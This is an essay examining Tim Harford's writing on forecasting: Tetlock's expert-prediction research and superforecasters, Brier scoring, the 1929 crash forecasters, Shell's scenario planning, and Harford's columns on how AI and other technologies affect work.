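# Tim Harford on the limits of forecasting, from Tetlock's experts to AI

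## What Tetlock found about expert predictions, and what Harford made of it

Tim Harford is a British economist and journalist. He writes a long-running Financial Times column, "The Undercover Economist", and presents *More or Less*, a BBC radio programme about statistics, and the podcast *Cautionary Tales*. According to his website's *Biography* page, he has written ten books and once worked for Shell and the World Bank. He used to be a scenario planner. Scenario planners write several plausible accounts of the future so that an organisation can test its decisions against them, without predicting which will come true. For well over a decade he has argued that experts predict politics and economics badly, and that most public predictions are not serious attempts to see the future. In October 2026 he extended the argument to AI in two columns about AI forecasting systems and the odds that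 AI kills everyone.

Most of the evidence that experts predict badly comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent about twenty years collecting their forecasts. On average, the experts did little better than chance. Tetlock then helped run a team of volunteers in a forecasting tournament, and some of them did very well. Harford has drawn on this work since 2011 and mostly gets the details right. Any problems are in his one-line summaries.

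### The twenty-year study

In the 1980s eminent analysts of the cold war held contradictory views about how it was going, and events didn't seem to change anyone's mind. Someone who had expected a hardliner in Moscow and got Gorbachev could always say he had been nearly right. Tetlock wanted predictions that ruled out this excuse. He recruited economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, all anonymous volunteers, as Gardner and Tetlock (2011) explain in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*. They typically had a doctorate and about 12 years' experience in their field.

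A forecasting question needs a definite event and a date so that someone can score the answers. Harford (2018), in *Why good forecasters become better people*, gives two of Tetlock's questions: whether Saddam Hussein would be president of Iraq on 31 December 2002, and whether Italy's government debt would be between 70 and 90 per cent of GDP in December 1998. Jason Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, describes the basic format, which offered three possible answers, such as GDP growth below 1.75 per cent, between 1.75 and 3.25, or above 3.25. The expert divided ten points among the three according to how likely each seemed, and Tetlock then waited for the outcome.

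Harford (2014), in *How to see into the future*, puts the totals at almost 300 experts, 27,500 forecasts and 18 years. The first two figures are consistent with those David Epstein gave in an *Atlantic* article quoted by UnHerd (2019). He counted 284 experts and 82,361 probability estimates, and because each question had three answers, that makes about 27,450 forecasts. The 18 years are less exact, though this doesn't affect Harford's argument. He counts from 1987 to 2005, when Tetlock published the results as *Expert Political Judgment*, whereas Tetlock and Gardner, in *Superforecasting* (2015), date the research from 1984 to 2004.

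### How to score a forecast

Tetlock scored his experts on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match results, so about 70% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely will happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. A forecaster can be well calibrated and still unhelpful. If it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

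The Brier score rolls both qualities into one number. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Suppose ten events are in question and seven of them happen.

| What the forecaster says | Sum of the squared gaps | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
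| 50% every time | 10 × 0.25 = 2.50 | 0.25 |
| 90% every time | 7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81 = 2.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% every time | 7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49 = 2.10 | 0.21 |
| 90% for five events that all happen, 40% for five of which two happen | 5 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.36 + 3 × 0.16 = 1.25 | 0.125 |

The confident forecaster in the second row favored the right outcome seven times out of ten but scored no better than someone who answered 50% every time. Each of the three misses added a penalty of 0.81, and together they cancelled the gain from the seven hits. Dropping to 70% fixes the calibration and brings the score to 0.21, the lowest possible for anyone who gives all ten events the same probability. To score lower, a forecaster has to know something about how the events differ, as in the last row.

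### What Tetlock found

Tetlock compared the experts with an imaginary chimpanzee throwing darts, which gives each of the three answers a one-third chance. The average expert was only slightly more accurate than the chimp. A crude rule that always predicted more of the same was slightly more accurate than the average expert, and formal statistical models were the most accurate.

Hardly anything on an expert's CV made their predictions more accurate. Years of experience and political leanings made no difference, and experts did no better inside their own speciality than outside it. Collins takes this to mean that knowing a subject increased experts' confidence more than their accuracy. Harford adds that the most famous experts did somewhat worse than the obscure ones. How far ahead the experts were predicting did matter a good deal. Tetlock and Gardner report that experts found it easiest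 to beat chance on questions about the coming year, and that their accuracy fell towards chance at three to five years.

Accuracy also varied with style of thinking. Tetlock borrowed two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who had taken them from a fragment of Greek verse in which the fox knows many things and the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs apply a single idea to every subject and are quick to call things certain or impossible. Foxes combine ideas from many sources, often say "however", and doubt that anyone can predict politics very well. Hedgehogs did much worse than random guessing, while foxes beat it, and occasionally the rule of predicting more of the same, by small margins. Foxes were also readier to learn. When a result surprised them, they shifted their opinions about 59% as far as their own earlier odds required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs.

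Harford wrote in 2014 that foxes were "merely less awful than the hedgehogs", which is harsh but about right. Gardner and Tetlock claim only "modest" insight for the foxes, and Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reads the main chart in Tetlock's book as putting every group of human experts below the simple algorithms. Foxes also had a weakness of their own, which showed when Tetlock asked some experts to split a question, such as whether Canada would break up, into many detailed sub-scenarios and give each a probability. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but the totals averaged 1.58 overall and 2.09 for foxes. After the foxes had scaled their numbers back down, they forecast no better than hedgehogs. This result is awkward for anyone who hopes that imagining scenarios improves forecasts, though scenario planners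 of Harford's sort do not usually attach probabilities.

When the finance professor John Cochrane defended hedgehogs in 2011, Gardner and Tetlock replied in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011) that Tetlock had already considered each of his defences. Tetlock's own hedgehogs had pleaded near misses, or said that they had made "the right mistake" by erring on the safe side. He adjusted the scoring to allow for such pleas, but this did not close the gap with the foxes. A better argument for hedgehogs is that the average of all their forecasts was about as accurate as the average of all the foxes', because the wild errors cancelled out.

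### The Good Judgment Project

None of this shows how well people could forecast if they worked at it. To find out, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began a forecasting tournament in 2011. Five research teams had to submit forecasts every morning from September 2011 to June 2015, giving probabilities for clearly defined events with deadlines. They answered nearly five hundred questions about world affairs in all, using any method they liked. The organisers scored the forecasts against what happened, and the team with the lowest Brier score won.

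Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one of the five, the Good Judgment Project. More than 20,000 volunteers made forecasts for it over four years. Tetlock and Gardner call them laypeople, and few were professional analysts, but the group was unusual in that 83% were men and more than half had postgraduate training. The project averaged their forecasts and then moved the average further from 50%. It did this because when several people each arrive at 70% from different evidence, their combined evidence should support a figure higher than 70%.

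The researchers gave a random selection of the volunteers a short course on probability, which covered common biases and the habit of asking how often similar things have happened before. The course improved their accuracy by roughly 10% for the whole year. (Harford says it took 20 minutes; Tetlock and Gardner say about 60.) Some of the gain may have come from effort, since trained forecasters also made more predictions per question, but Kokotajlo thinks the training also had a direct effect. Teamwork helped more than the training, and teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals.

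Each year the project picked the top 2% of its forecasters, named them superforecasters and put them in teams. The project beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. It beat rival university teams by 30% to 70%, and IARPA dropped those teams after two years. Tetlock says it also did 25% or 30% better than a prediction market inside the intelligence community, where professional analysts with classified information traded on the same sort of question. This compared a pooled forecast with a market, so it is weak evidence of how a single superforecaster would fare against a single analyst.

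All of these percentages are reductions in the Brier score. Kokotajlo uses a version of the scale that runs from 0 to 2. Halved to match the table above, his scores for the second year's questions are about 0.27 for random guessing and 0.07 for the best superforecaster. Someone who says 93% each time and is right 93% of the time scores about the same as that superforecaster.

Luck cannot account for much of the superforecasters' success. About 70% of them kept their status from one year to the next, and across all the forecasters the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next year's was 0.65. There is no evidence, though, that superforecasters are a distinct kind of person, as their name suggests. Scott Alexander pointed out in his Slate Star Codex review of *Superforecasting* that two per cent of forecasters will always be in the top two per cent, and the same holds for any other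 cutoff the researchers choose.

Mellers told Harford that the thinking style most closely associated with accurate forecasting was "actively open-minded thinking", which psychologists measure by asking people whether they agree with statements such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness." Intelligence and political knowledge also helped. Tetlock rates commitment to updating and self-improvement about three times as high as intelligence, though Kokotajlo looked for the data behind that figure and found none.

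On 1 April 2013 Tetlock emailed Harford an invitation to take part, but Harford "elected not to participate", for reasons he does not give. He still called the results "quite astonishing" and concluded that the cynics had been too hasty. When he asked Terry Murray, the project manager, how to be a good forecaster, Murray replied, "Keep score." Harford builds on that answer. He thinks the most basic explanation of the superforecasters' success is that they had one aim, to be right, and constant feedback on whether they were.

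That is a plausible explanation of why tournament forecasters do better than television pundits, but it cannot explain why superforecasters beat the other contestants, who had the same aim and got the same feedback. The contrast between hopeless experts and gifted amateurs is also not quite as sharp as Harford makes it. Most of the tournament's questions looked ahead more than a month and less than a year, and Tetlock's experts had done best at a range of a year. The superforecasters also mostly weren't compared with statistical models, which had beaten the experts. Members of the project say in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* that they had no statistical models or model forecasts available for most of the questions. The tournament established that some people forecast much better than others over a range of months.

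### Does nobody know anything?

Harford's first and most careful account of Tetlock is in *Adapt* (2011), a book about solving problems by trial and error. In a passage quoted in diasyrmus's reading notes on the book, he writes that Tetlock's results "clearly show that experts do outperform non-experts". He says experts' insights are real but limited, because the world is too complicated for anyone to analyse with much success. In *An Uncertain World II*, the blogger Tom Slee (2011) agreed that Tetlock gives us reason not to trust experts, but accused Harford of arguing like a hedgehog himself by applying one big idea, trial and error, to everything from climate change to choreography. The criticism has some merit, but it applies more to Harford's remedy than to his reading of Tetlock.

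In 2018 Harford gave a shorter, less careful summary of Tetlock's results than he had before. He wrote that it was "only a modest oversimplification" to sum them up in the screenwriter William Goldman's line that nobody knows anything.

The oversimplification is more than modest. The experts beat the Berkeley undergraduates whom Tetlock used as a stand-in for unsophisticated forecasters. That was a low standard, since the students did worse than the chimp, as the interviewers note in 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*. Still, the experts knew something that bright students did not. They also predicted the next year better than five years ahead, which suggests they weren't just guessing.

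The economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks *Expert Political Judgment* may be the best book ever written on political psychology, complained on Econlib (2007) that its questions were "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps". Tetlock deliberately left out what he called dumb questions, the ones with obvious answers, and his three options were all sensible, with none as absurd as GDP growing by a million per cent. A chimp choosing at random therefore benefited from the expert knowledge that went into the wording of the questions, while the experts got no credit for the outcomes they would have ruled out.

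Caplan is right about the chimp, but his objection helps the experts much less against the more-of-the-same rule. If the survey had included a hundred more dumb questions, the experts would have pulled far ahead of the chimp, but a rule that predicts no change would also have got nearly all of those questions right. Collins similarly says that simple extrapolation is the proper baseline, and the experts do worse than that baseline. He partly excuses them because they were filling in a survey with nothing at stake and probably answered without much thought, but he wonders why they did no better in their own fields, where they should already have had a worked-out view.

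Other critics deny that forecasting is a fair test of expertise. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), a political scientist who builds forecasting models, holds that experts are people who know an unusual number of facts about a subject, and that their training doesn't teach them to turn those facts into predictions. On this view, Tetlock's method undervalues experts because much of their useful advice is on matters where they broadly agree. The damage, on the same view, comes when politicians pick whichever extreme opinion suits them. The Arab Spring supports this side. American intelligence analysts had often said that Tunisia and Egypt had the forces that could produce unrest. They did not predict that a fruit seller's protest in December 2010 would set them off, and it is hard to see how anyone could have.

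Harford (2026) responds in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that experts are very good at plausible self-justification, and that a prediction that comes out right or wrong gives us new evidence about their explanations. That seems correct up to a point. If someone's theory of how a country works never improves their forecasts about that country, even a year ahead, the theory has a problem. But a failed forecast of *when* a regime will fall is weak evidence against an expert's account of *why* it is fragile, and "nobody knows anything" doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of knowledge.

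Tetlock has lost patience with summaries of this kind. He and Gardner write that people came to retell his message as "all expert forecasts are useless", which they call nonsense. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said it was "a somewhat dangerous misreading" of his book to think it justified ignoring what experts said about the consequences of Brexit, a view he associated with the politician Michael Gove and the comedian John Cleese. He did not claim the experts were bound to be right, only that ignoring them completely was dangerous.

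Harford does not share that view. Right after the Goldman line he introduces the superforecasters, and in October 2026 he again follows specialists "barely more predictive than dart-throwing chimps" with a select group of "genuinely skilled" forecasters. But the 2018 and 2026 columns both omit a point he had made in 2011, that specialists know more than the rest of us and that it helps them a little. A reader of either column learns that a few gifted people can forecast and that specialists more or less cannot.

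## Why people make forecasts, and what Harford learned from scenario planning

Harford argues that forecasts have a poor record because hardly anyone who makes one is trying to see into the future. A newspaper columnist who predicts the fate of the European Union wants to support an argument. A guest in a television studio is making conversation, and a corporate planner may be defending last year's decisions. In 2014 Harford called most predictions "advertisements, conversation pieces, declarations of tribal loyalty". A prediction can serve any of these purposes without coming true, so few people check whether it did, and forecasters who never check can't learn from their mistakes. He told Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, that most forecasters don't have strong incentives to be accurate.

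Harford's clearest examples come from politicians, whose statements he thinks were never really intended as forecasts. In October 2016 David Davis, the minister in charge of taking Britain out of the EU, said that Brexit would have no downside. On election night in 2015 Paddy Ashdown, a former leader of the Liberal Democrats, promised to eat his hat if the exit poll was right. In *The problem with P(doom)*, a column on the odds of an AI catastrophe, Harford (2026) adds a stranger motive, self-preservation, with a story from a book by Carissa Véliz. After the astrologer of Louis XI of France correctly predicted a death at court, the king decided to execute him, but first asked him to predict his own death. The astrologer said he would die three days before the king, which gave the king a reason to keep him alive.

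All this applies more to pundits than to Tetlock's experts, who were anonymous and so had nothing to advertise. Tetlock was also scoring their forecasts, yet they still barely beat chance. Part of the reason must be that the questions were hard, even for someone who sincerely wanted to get them right.

### Babson, Fisher and Keynes

Harford's main example is the Wall Street crash of 1929. Roger Babson, an American entrepreneur with no serious academic credentials, sold economic forecasts by subscription. In 1920 he had 12,000 subscribers and revenue of $1.35 million. His main product was a chart based on an idea he took from Isaac Newton, that an equal and opposite contraction would follow every expansion.

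On 5 September 1929 Babson told a business conference that "sooner or later" a crash would take 60 to 80 points, or about 20%, off the Dow Jones index. Shares fell 3% that afternoon and recovered the next day. The great crash began on 29 October, and within a fortnight the market was down by almost half. Babson advertised in the *New York Times* that his clients had been prepared, and the slogan "Be Right with Babson" appeared in subway cars.

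Babson's prediction would hardly count as a hit in a forecasting tournament, because he gave no deadline and the market fell more than twice as far as he had said it would. He had also been wrong for years during the boom of the 1920s, when anyone who followed his advice missed large gains. Nobody added up his record, so the misses did him little harm, and he was still rich when he died.

Irving Fisher was a far better economist, and perhaps the most famous one in the world. Two weeks before the crash he announced that stocks had reached "what looks like a permanently high plateau". Fisher doesn't fit the theory that forecasters aren't serious, because he believed his forecasts enough to bet on them with borrowed money.

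Borrowing magnifies losses as well as gains. Fisher had a big holding in the stationery company Remington Rand, whose shares fell from $58 before the crash to $28 in 1930. An investor who had paid $58 in cash would have kept nearly half of it, but one who had borrowed $29 of the price would have owned a share worth less than the loan. Fisher bought more, and the price soon dropped to $1. Harford points out that debt alone did not ruin him, because his earlier gains were so large that he could have sold up and lived comfortably. But he had told everyone that the crash was "largely psychological", kept waiting for the recovery, and died in poverty.

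John Maynard Keynes didn't see the crash coming either, and lost heavily. When he began managing money for King's College, Cambridge, he moved it between kinds of investment according to where he thought the economy was heading. After several years he was almost 20% behind the market. He then gave up forecasting the economy, bought shares in well-managed companies that paid good dividends, and kept them. The financial economists David Chambers and Elroy Dimson found that over a quarter of a century he beat the market by an average of six percentage points a year, enough to finish with roughly four times as much money. He was still making predictions of a sort when he picked companies, but he no longer needed to know when the next recession would come.

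Harford concludes that Fisher's forecasts were no worse than Keynes's, and that Fisher's mistake was to depend on them. The amount someone has staked on a forecast limits the harm it can do if it is wrong, and the stake is often easier to change than the forecast. Harford applied this idea when deciding whether to leave London for Oxford. According to the newspaper profile *Tim Harford* (Mesure, 2013), he was stuck until he stopped weighing "imponderable pros and cons" and asked what would happen if the move was a mistake. The family rented at first.

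### How Shell came to write scenarios

An oil company can't put off a commitment the way a home buyer can by renting first. In the early 1970s a new oil facility typically took five years to bring into service and fifteen to pay off, so Shell had to depend on some view of the distant future. Since 1965 it had relied on a computerised planning system that covered the next six years and assumed existing trends would continue. In *Scenarios*, Pierre Wack (1985) describes how the company replaced that system with scenario planning, which he, a French economist, directed at Shell's head office from 1971 to 1981.

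He complained that forecasts are right often enough to win managers' trust, and then fail at the turning points, when managers need them most. This happens because most forecasts assume that tomorrow will resemble today. His evidence came from Stephen McNees of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, who had tracked the best-known forecasters of the American economy since 1970. They did quite well for more than half the period but made four very large errors. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median of five prominent forecasts was that the economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. The forecasters missed the recession even though McNees was keeping score, so Harford's remedy of scorekeeping evidently has limits.

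Wack's first scenarios, for Shell's French company, helped his team understand the situation better but were little help to anyone who had to make a decision. He combined two obvious unknowns, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would liberalise its oil market, into four futures. A set that Shell drew up for the whole group in 1971 had the same fault. The managers who read it were used to uncertainty, since they regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on exploration. But for those decisions they had geology to guide their judgement, whereas the scenarios only told them what was uncertain.

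They needed a way to tell what was already settled from what was still open. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, the effects will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later, and Benares two days after that. This is predictable because the rain has already fallen. Wack called such consequences "predetermined elements" and looked for them in the oil market.

Wack's team studied each producing country's reserves and its capacity to spend more oil money. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but couldn't usefully spend what it would earn by pumping at the rate Shell was counting on, so oil left in the ground looked like a better investment than money in the bank. Iran could use the money, but the team expected its reserves to start falling after about five years, and then it would do better to raise prices than to pump more. Demand was rising by about 20% a year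 in Japan alone, and Wack concluded that no country had both the oil and the motive to meet the growth in demand.

In September 1972 Wack showed Shell's top managers six scenarios. In three of them, oil supply was disrupted around 1975, when producers and companies were due to renegotiate prices. These three differed in whether private companies, governments or nobody dealt with the disruption. In the other three there was enough oil. Wack thought these were implausible and included them to show managers what business as usual would require.

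He nicknamed one of these the "three-miracles" scenario. Oil companies would have to find huge reserves in every promising region at once, and the producing countries would have to pump as much as their customers wanted. There would also have to be no wars or accidents, because no spare capacity would be left to cover them. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of the necessary finds at 30% in each region. If there were only three regions and their chances were independent, the chance of success in all of them would be under 3%.

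The managers enjoyed the presentations, but in the following months no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on them. Wack was shocked. He decided that managers choose among the options that make sense within their own picture of the world, which he called a "microcosm", and that a scenario is wasted unless it changes that picture. In 1973 he tailored the message to each group's concerns. He told the exploration managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions. He told the refiners and marketers, who had always seen oil demand grow faster than the economy, that they were about to become a low-growth industry. He also dropped the plentiful-oil scenarios and added two "phantoms", in which the crisis arrived five or fifteen years late, so that managers could estimate how much they would regret preparing too soon.

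That October, Arab producers imposed an oil embargo over Western support for Israel in the Yom Kippur War. The price of crude rose from around $2.50 to $11 a barrel within weeks. In a history marking forty years of its scenarios, Shell (2013) says it gained billions of dollars by selling refineries and installations or deciding not to replace them.

Shell now says its scenarios are "absolutely not predictions", but the famous ones came close to being predictions. Wack writes that by 1973 his team did not know when the disruption would come or how high prices would go, "but we knew it would happen". That is a forecast without a date, and the earlier guess of 1975 was only about two years out. It was a good forecast because the team had worked out what the producers wanted. The team did less well on what followed. Michael Jefferson (2022), a former chief economist at Shell, recalls in *Scenarios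 over 50 years* that his colleagues expected the oil exporters to have serious trouble recycling their surplus revenue, but that trouble did not occur. He still considers alternative futures "a huge advantage".

### What Harford took from it

Harford arrived at Shell more than twenty years later. In an interview for Numberphile's *The Importance of Numbers* (2020), he says he turned down a corporate job there to take a master's degree in economics, but worked in the company's scenario planning department before, during and after the degree, through summer internships and consulting. Mesure adds that he worked there for Vince Cable, later a cabinet minister. By her account, Harford worked briefly as a management consultant in 1999, returned to Shell for three years, and joined the *Financial Times* in 2003.

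By Harford's time at Shell, the company usually wrote its scenarios in pairs. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), a former Shell scenario planner and a former Shell executive, explain in their short history *Living in the Futures* that managers who saw three scenarios were tempted to take the middle one as a best guess. Harford describes a storyteller who convinces an audience of one future, perhaps one in which solar power overturns the oil industry. The storyteller then announces that this isn't going to happen and tells a contradictory story that is just as convincing.

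*People connections*, the pair of scenarios Shell published in 2002, shows how this can test a decision. In "Business Class", a globally connected elite and the United States lead the world towards economic integration. In "Prism", people organise their lives around local cultures and roots, and regional groupings matter more than global institutions. The booklet closes with three questions. What would your organisation do differently in the coming year if you were certain that Business Class was accurate? What if you were certain of Prism? What will you actually do, given that you can't be certain of either? If Fisher had asked himself the same questions about a rising and a falling market, he would have had to notice that he couldn't survive a falling one.

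Harford says he mostly valued the company and the conversation. In a film that Shell made in 2013, he recalls that the work took him out of the "familiar silo of economics". He told Numberphile about mixing economic ideas with what he heard from, for example, an anthropologist who had spent twenty years in Nigeria. In 2018 he added that on a contentious subject it can feel safer to talk about possible futures than to argue about the present. South Africa offers some support for this. In 1991 a member of Shell's team helped to write scenarios there. Wilkinson and Kupers, who are hardly neutral, believe those scenarios got both the African National Congress and the white government to pay attention to economic development.

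In one experiment, Mellers, Tetlock and a third psychologist, Hal Arkes, recruited people for a forecasting tournament lasting several months, then randomly assigned some to the tournament and others to a control group that made no forecasts. One question was whether President Trump would announce within his first 100 days that the US was leaving the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement. Harford reports that by the end, the forecasters had moderated their views on various policies and were less inclined to assume that the other side was full of extremists. He suggests that forecasting, like being asked to explain how a flush lavatory works, soon shows people how little they know.

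Random assignment makes this much better evidence than the memories of people who liked a workshop. But Harford gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the change, and in an experiment lasting months, the people who drop out may differ from those who stay. The result also may not apply to scenario planners, because the participants made forecasts that could turn out wrong and scenario planners usually don't. Harford notes that moderate views aren't always better. He still ends the column by suggesting that we regard any good forecast this open-minded thinking produces as "the icing on the cake".

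In 2026 Harford gave an example from Kees van der Heijden, who took over Shell's scenario team in 1988. Van der Heijden once met planners from a big maker of mainframes, the large central computers that companies and governments used. They had carefully forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, but had given little thought to which machines would supply it in the 1980s and 1990s. Laptops and games consoles ended up supplying much of it. Harford says the company should have thrown away its graphs and hired a science-fiction writer.

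This is a good argument against forecasting the wrong thing, but a weaker one against forecasting itself. "What share of computing power will be in mainframes in 1990?" is a question whose answers can be scored, and a decent answer would have been worth a great deal to the company. But someone has to think of the question first, and scenario planning could help with that by having a group tell unusual stories about the future.

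### Whether scenarios work

Wilkinson and Kupers interviewed almost every surviving veteran of Shell's scenario work, and they admire it. But they admit that they have "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating events better than other companies, and they call the usual account of the 1970s oil crises a mythology. Shell wasn't alone in expecting trouble. Jenny Andersson's *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on the scenario archives in Oxford, mentions an earlier BP study that foresaw OPEC, the producers' organisation, restricting supply.

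Shell's scenario planning programme was nearly shut down at least three times, and the company's top managers largely ignored it in the 1980s. Executives elsewhere have mixed opinions of the method. McKinsey's *Overcoming obstacles to effective scenario planning* reports a 2013 survey in which 40% of respondents described it as largely ineffective.

Wilkinson and Kupers argue that the benefits are mostly indirect, such as leaders who are more comfortable with an uncertain future. This may be true, but it is very hard to check. In Prism, oil sells for $10 to $12 a barrel as 2020 approaches, but the real price was several times higher for most of the 2010s. Nobody can call this a failed prediction, because Shell never claimed it would happen. Yet Shell credits its scenarios with helping it to anticipate the oil shock of 1979 and the decline of the Soviet Union, and with highlighting the conditions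 behind the Arab Spring. Babson did roughly the same thing when he advertised his successful forecasts and disclaimed his failures.

Harford also writes that considering alternative scenarios reduces overconfidence. There is reason to doubt this, because imagining detailed sub-scenarios led Tetlock's foxes to assign far too much probability. Managers who have just heard a vivid story may make the same error, even if nobody writes down a number.

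Duncan Green, who worked for Oxfam, found the exercises dull. Green (2014), in *Why scenario planning is a waste of time*, recalls government workshops, usually run by former oil-company planners, where participants repeated what they had read that week in *The Economist* and then spent ages on catchy names for the four boxes of a grid. He would rather organisations noticed sooner what was already happening. Oxfam's researchers found out that food prices had taken off in 2008 because journalists rang for a comment. Wack might have agreed with much of this, since the grid sounds like his own early French scenarios, and his best work came from closely examining facts about oil producers that were already available.

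Andersson objects that Shell used the scenarios to answer OPEC and the environmentalists of the 1970s, who both described oil as a limited resource. She argues that Shell also used them to promote a future in which innovation overcame the limits and multinational companies led the way. Some scenarios were about managing opposition. A 1979 Shell planning document dealt with the constraints that modern society placed on business, and the planners proposed to involve local people early so that they would accept large projects. Andersson found no evidence in the archives that Shell used scenarios to dismiss early warnings of climate change, and hardly any mention of climate change before the late 1980s.

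Harford's account of why people make forecasts also applies to scenarios. Wack's team took its early scenarios to Edward Heath, the British prime minister, and to the US State Department. Their warning was sound, but it came from a company that feared regulation and had its own reasons for wanting governments to see OPEC as a threat.

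## Why predictions about technology go wrong, and how forecasts of AI have fared

In *What we get wrong about technology*, Harford (2017) described two errors people make when they imagine the future. They watch the most sophisticated invention and miss the cheap, dull ones, and they imagine a new machine in a society that otherwise stays the same. He introduced these errors with a scene from *Blade Runner* (1982). The detective Rick Deckard falls in love with Rachael, an artificial human so lifelike that only an expert with special equipment can tell she isn't a real one, but when he wants to take her out for a drink, he calls her from a payphone. The mainframe maker that forecast demand for computing power but overlooked the laptop, a story Harford told nine years later, fits the same pattern.

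### Cheap paper and slow motors

When Harford was choosing fifty inventions for a book and BBC series on the modern economy, everyone he spoke to told him to include Gutenberg's printing press. He tells the story in the shorter version of *What we get wrong about technology*, which he wrote in 2018 for the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA), a London think tank. Gutenberg printed some of his bibles on animal-skin parchment, but a press makes money only by printing in bulk, and that required a cheaper surface, paper. Many world-changing inventions, Harford wrote, are "too cheap to remark on, even as they quietly reorder everything". He named this the "toilet-paper principle" because paper is now so cheap that people wipe themselves with it.

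Harford gave more examples in a 2023 talk, summarised in Mind the Product's *What we get wrong about technology by Tim Harford* (2023). Barbed wire was only about as good as a timber fence, but it was far cheaper and arrived when American settlers could gain ownership of farmland by fencing it off. Solar panels kept getting cheaper for fifty years while technologists talked about nuclear power.

This is good advice about where to look, but it doesn't identify which cheap products will matter. Harford picked his examples knowing how they had turned out, and plenty of cheap products never changed anything. The principle would not even have helped the makers of *Blade Runner* much, because the mobile phones that replaced payphones were expensive and sophisticated at first.

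Harford's account of the second error relies on the economic historian Paul David, who explained in a 1990 paper why American factories took so long to gain much from electricity. The motors were ready in the 1890s, but productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which turned a main drive-shaft. Secondary shafts and belts carried the power to the machines, so the machines had to stand near a shaft, and thousands of drip-oilers kept the system lubricated. Owners who replaced the steam engine with one huge electric motor but kept the rest of the system gained very little. The gains came when owners installed dozens of small motors and ran wires to them. They could then spread the factory out, arrange the machines in the order of the work and hang cranes from the ceiling. Workers now controlled their own machines, so they needed better training and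 a different system of pay.

Harford therefore suggests asking what else will have to change for an invention to work. A long list of changes is a reason to expect a delay, but it isn't enough to predict how long the delay will last or how much productivity will eventually rise. In one case the delay was thirty years. Harford claims no more than this, and says in the IEA article that he knows "as little about the future of technology as anyone else".

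### What Harford has written about AI and work

In the 2023 talk Harford guessed that computers, the internet, smartphones and AI could all change the world fundamentally, but that people would need a long time to work out how to use them. He has since published three columns about AI or labour-saving machines and work. None contains a forecast of how many jobs AI will destroy or how fast productivity will grow.

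In *Whose job is safe from AI?*, published in the *Financial Times* on 3 July 2025, Harford (2025) observes that most jobs are bundles of tasks, so a machine that takes over one task changes the rest of the job. The digital spreadsheet, launched in 1979, did the arithmetic that accounting clerks used to do, and the profession moved on to more interesting problems. The Jennifer unit, a headset that tells warehouse workers which item to pick up next, removed the last bit of thinking from a job that was already dull. Harford suggests that workers ask whether AI will do the most skilled part of their job or the low-skill remainder.

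He takes support from the MIT researchers David Autor and Neil Thompson, who compared accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Computers took over the same routine work in both jobs. What remained of accounting needed judgement, while inventory clerks became more like shelf-stackers. Harford reports that wages rose in the first job and fell in the second. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, also give the employment figures, which complicate his advice:

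| Occupation | Wages | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | up 39% | down 32% |
| Inventory clerks | down 13% | up 175% |

The job that became more expert paid better but employed a third fewer people, while the one that became easier paid worse and employed nearly three times as many. If AI takes over the boring part of someone's work, they may lose the job, but if they keep it they can perhaps expect better pay.

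In *What if AI just makes us work harder?*, published on 4 March 2026, Harford describes research at the University of California, Berkeley, on technology workers who felt far more productive with AI but were choosing to work longer and heading for burnout. He explains this with the example of a freelance programmer who can suddenly do ten hours' work in two. The programmer earns five times as much per hour and can afford to work less, which economists call the income effect. But an hour off now costs five times as much in lost earnings, which encourages the programmer to work more. This is the substitution effect, and economists can't tell from theory alone which effect is stronger. The programmer may also want to hurry, because once everyone has the same tools, code may become "as cheap as dust".

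Harford also found reasons for doubt in earlier office technology. PowerPoint led highly paid professionals to make their own slides badly, and email filled evenings with messages that nobody would have bothered to send by post. He says he does not mean that AI is useless or trivial. He writes only that we shall find out whether the Berkeley findings are a glimpse of everyone's future.

The third column, *Liberated by technology (again)* (Harford, October 2026), describes a Connecticut shirt factory where, in 1860, 400 sewing-machine workers made as many shirts as 2,000 people sewing by hand. Weekly output per worker rose from just under five shirts to 24, and weekly pay rose from $3 to $4, so the labour cost of each shirt fell from roughly 60 cents to 17. If people had gone on buying the same number of shirts, four out of five jobs would have gone. If they had bought twice as many, the factory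 would have needed 800 workers, and if they had bought five times as many, all 2,000.

Economists call this responsiveness to price the elasticity of demand. Harford's examples are washing machines, which led people to wash their clothes much more often, and dishwashers, which did not lead them to wash more dishes. He concludes that elasticity matters for AI and that consequences can be hard to foresee. This makes it hard to forecast jobs, because even someone who knew exactly what AI will be able to do would not know how much more software or legal advice people will want when it gets cheap.

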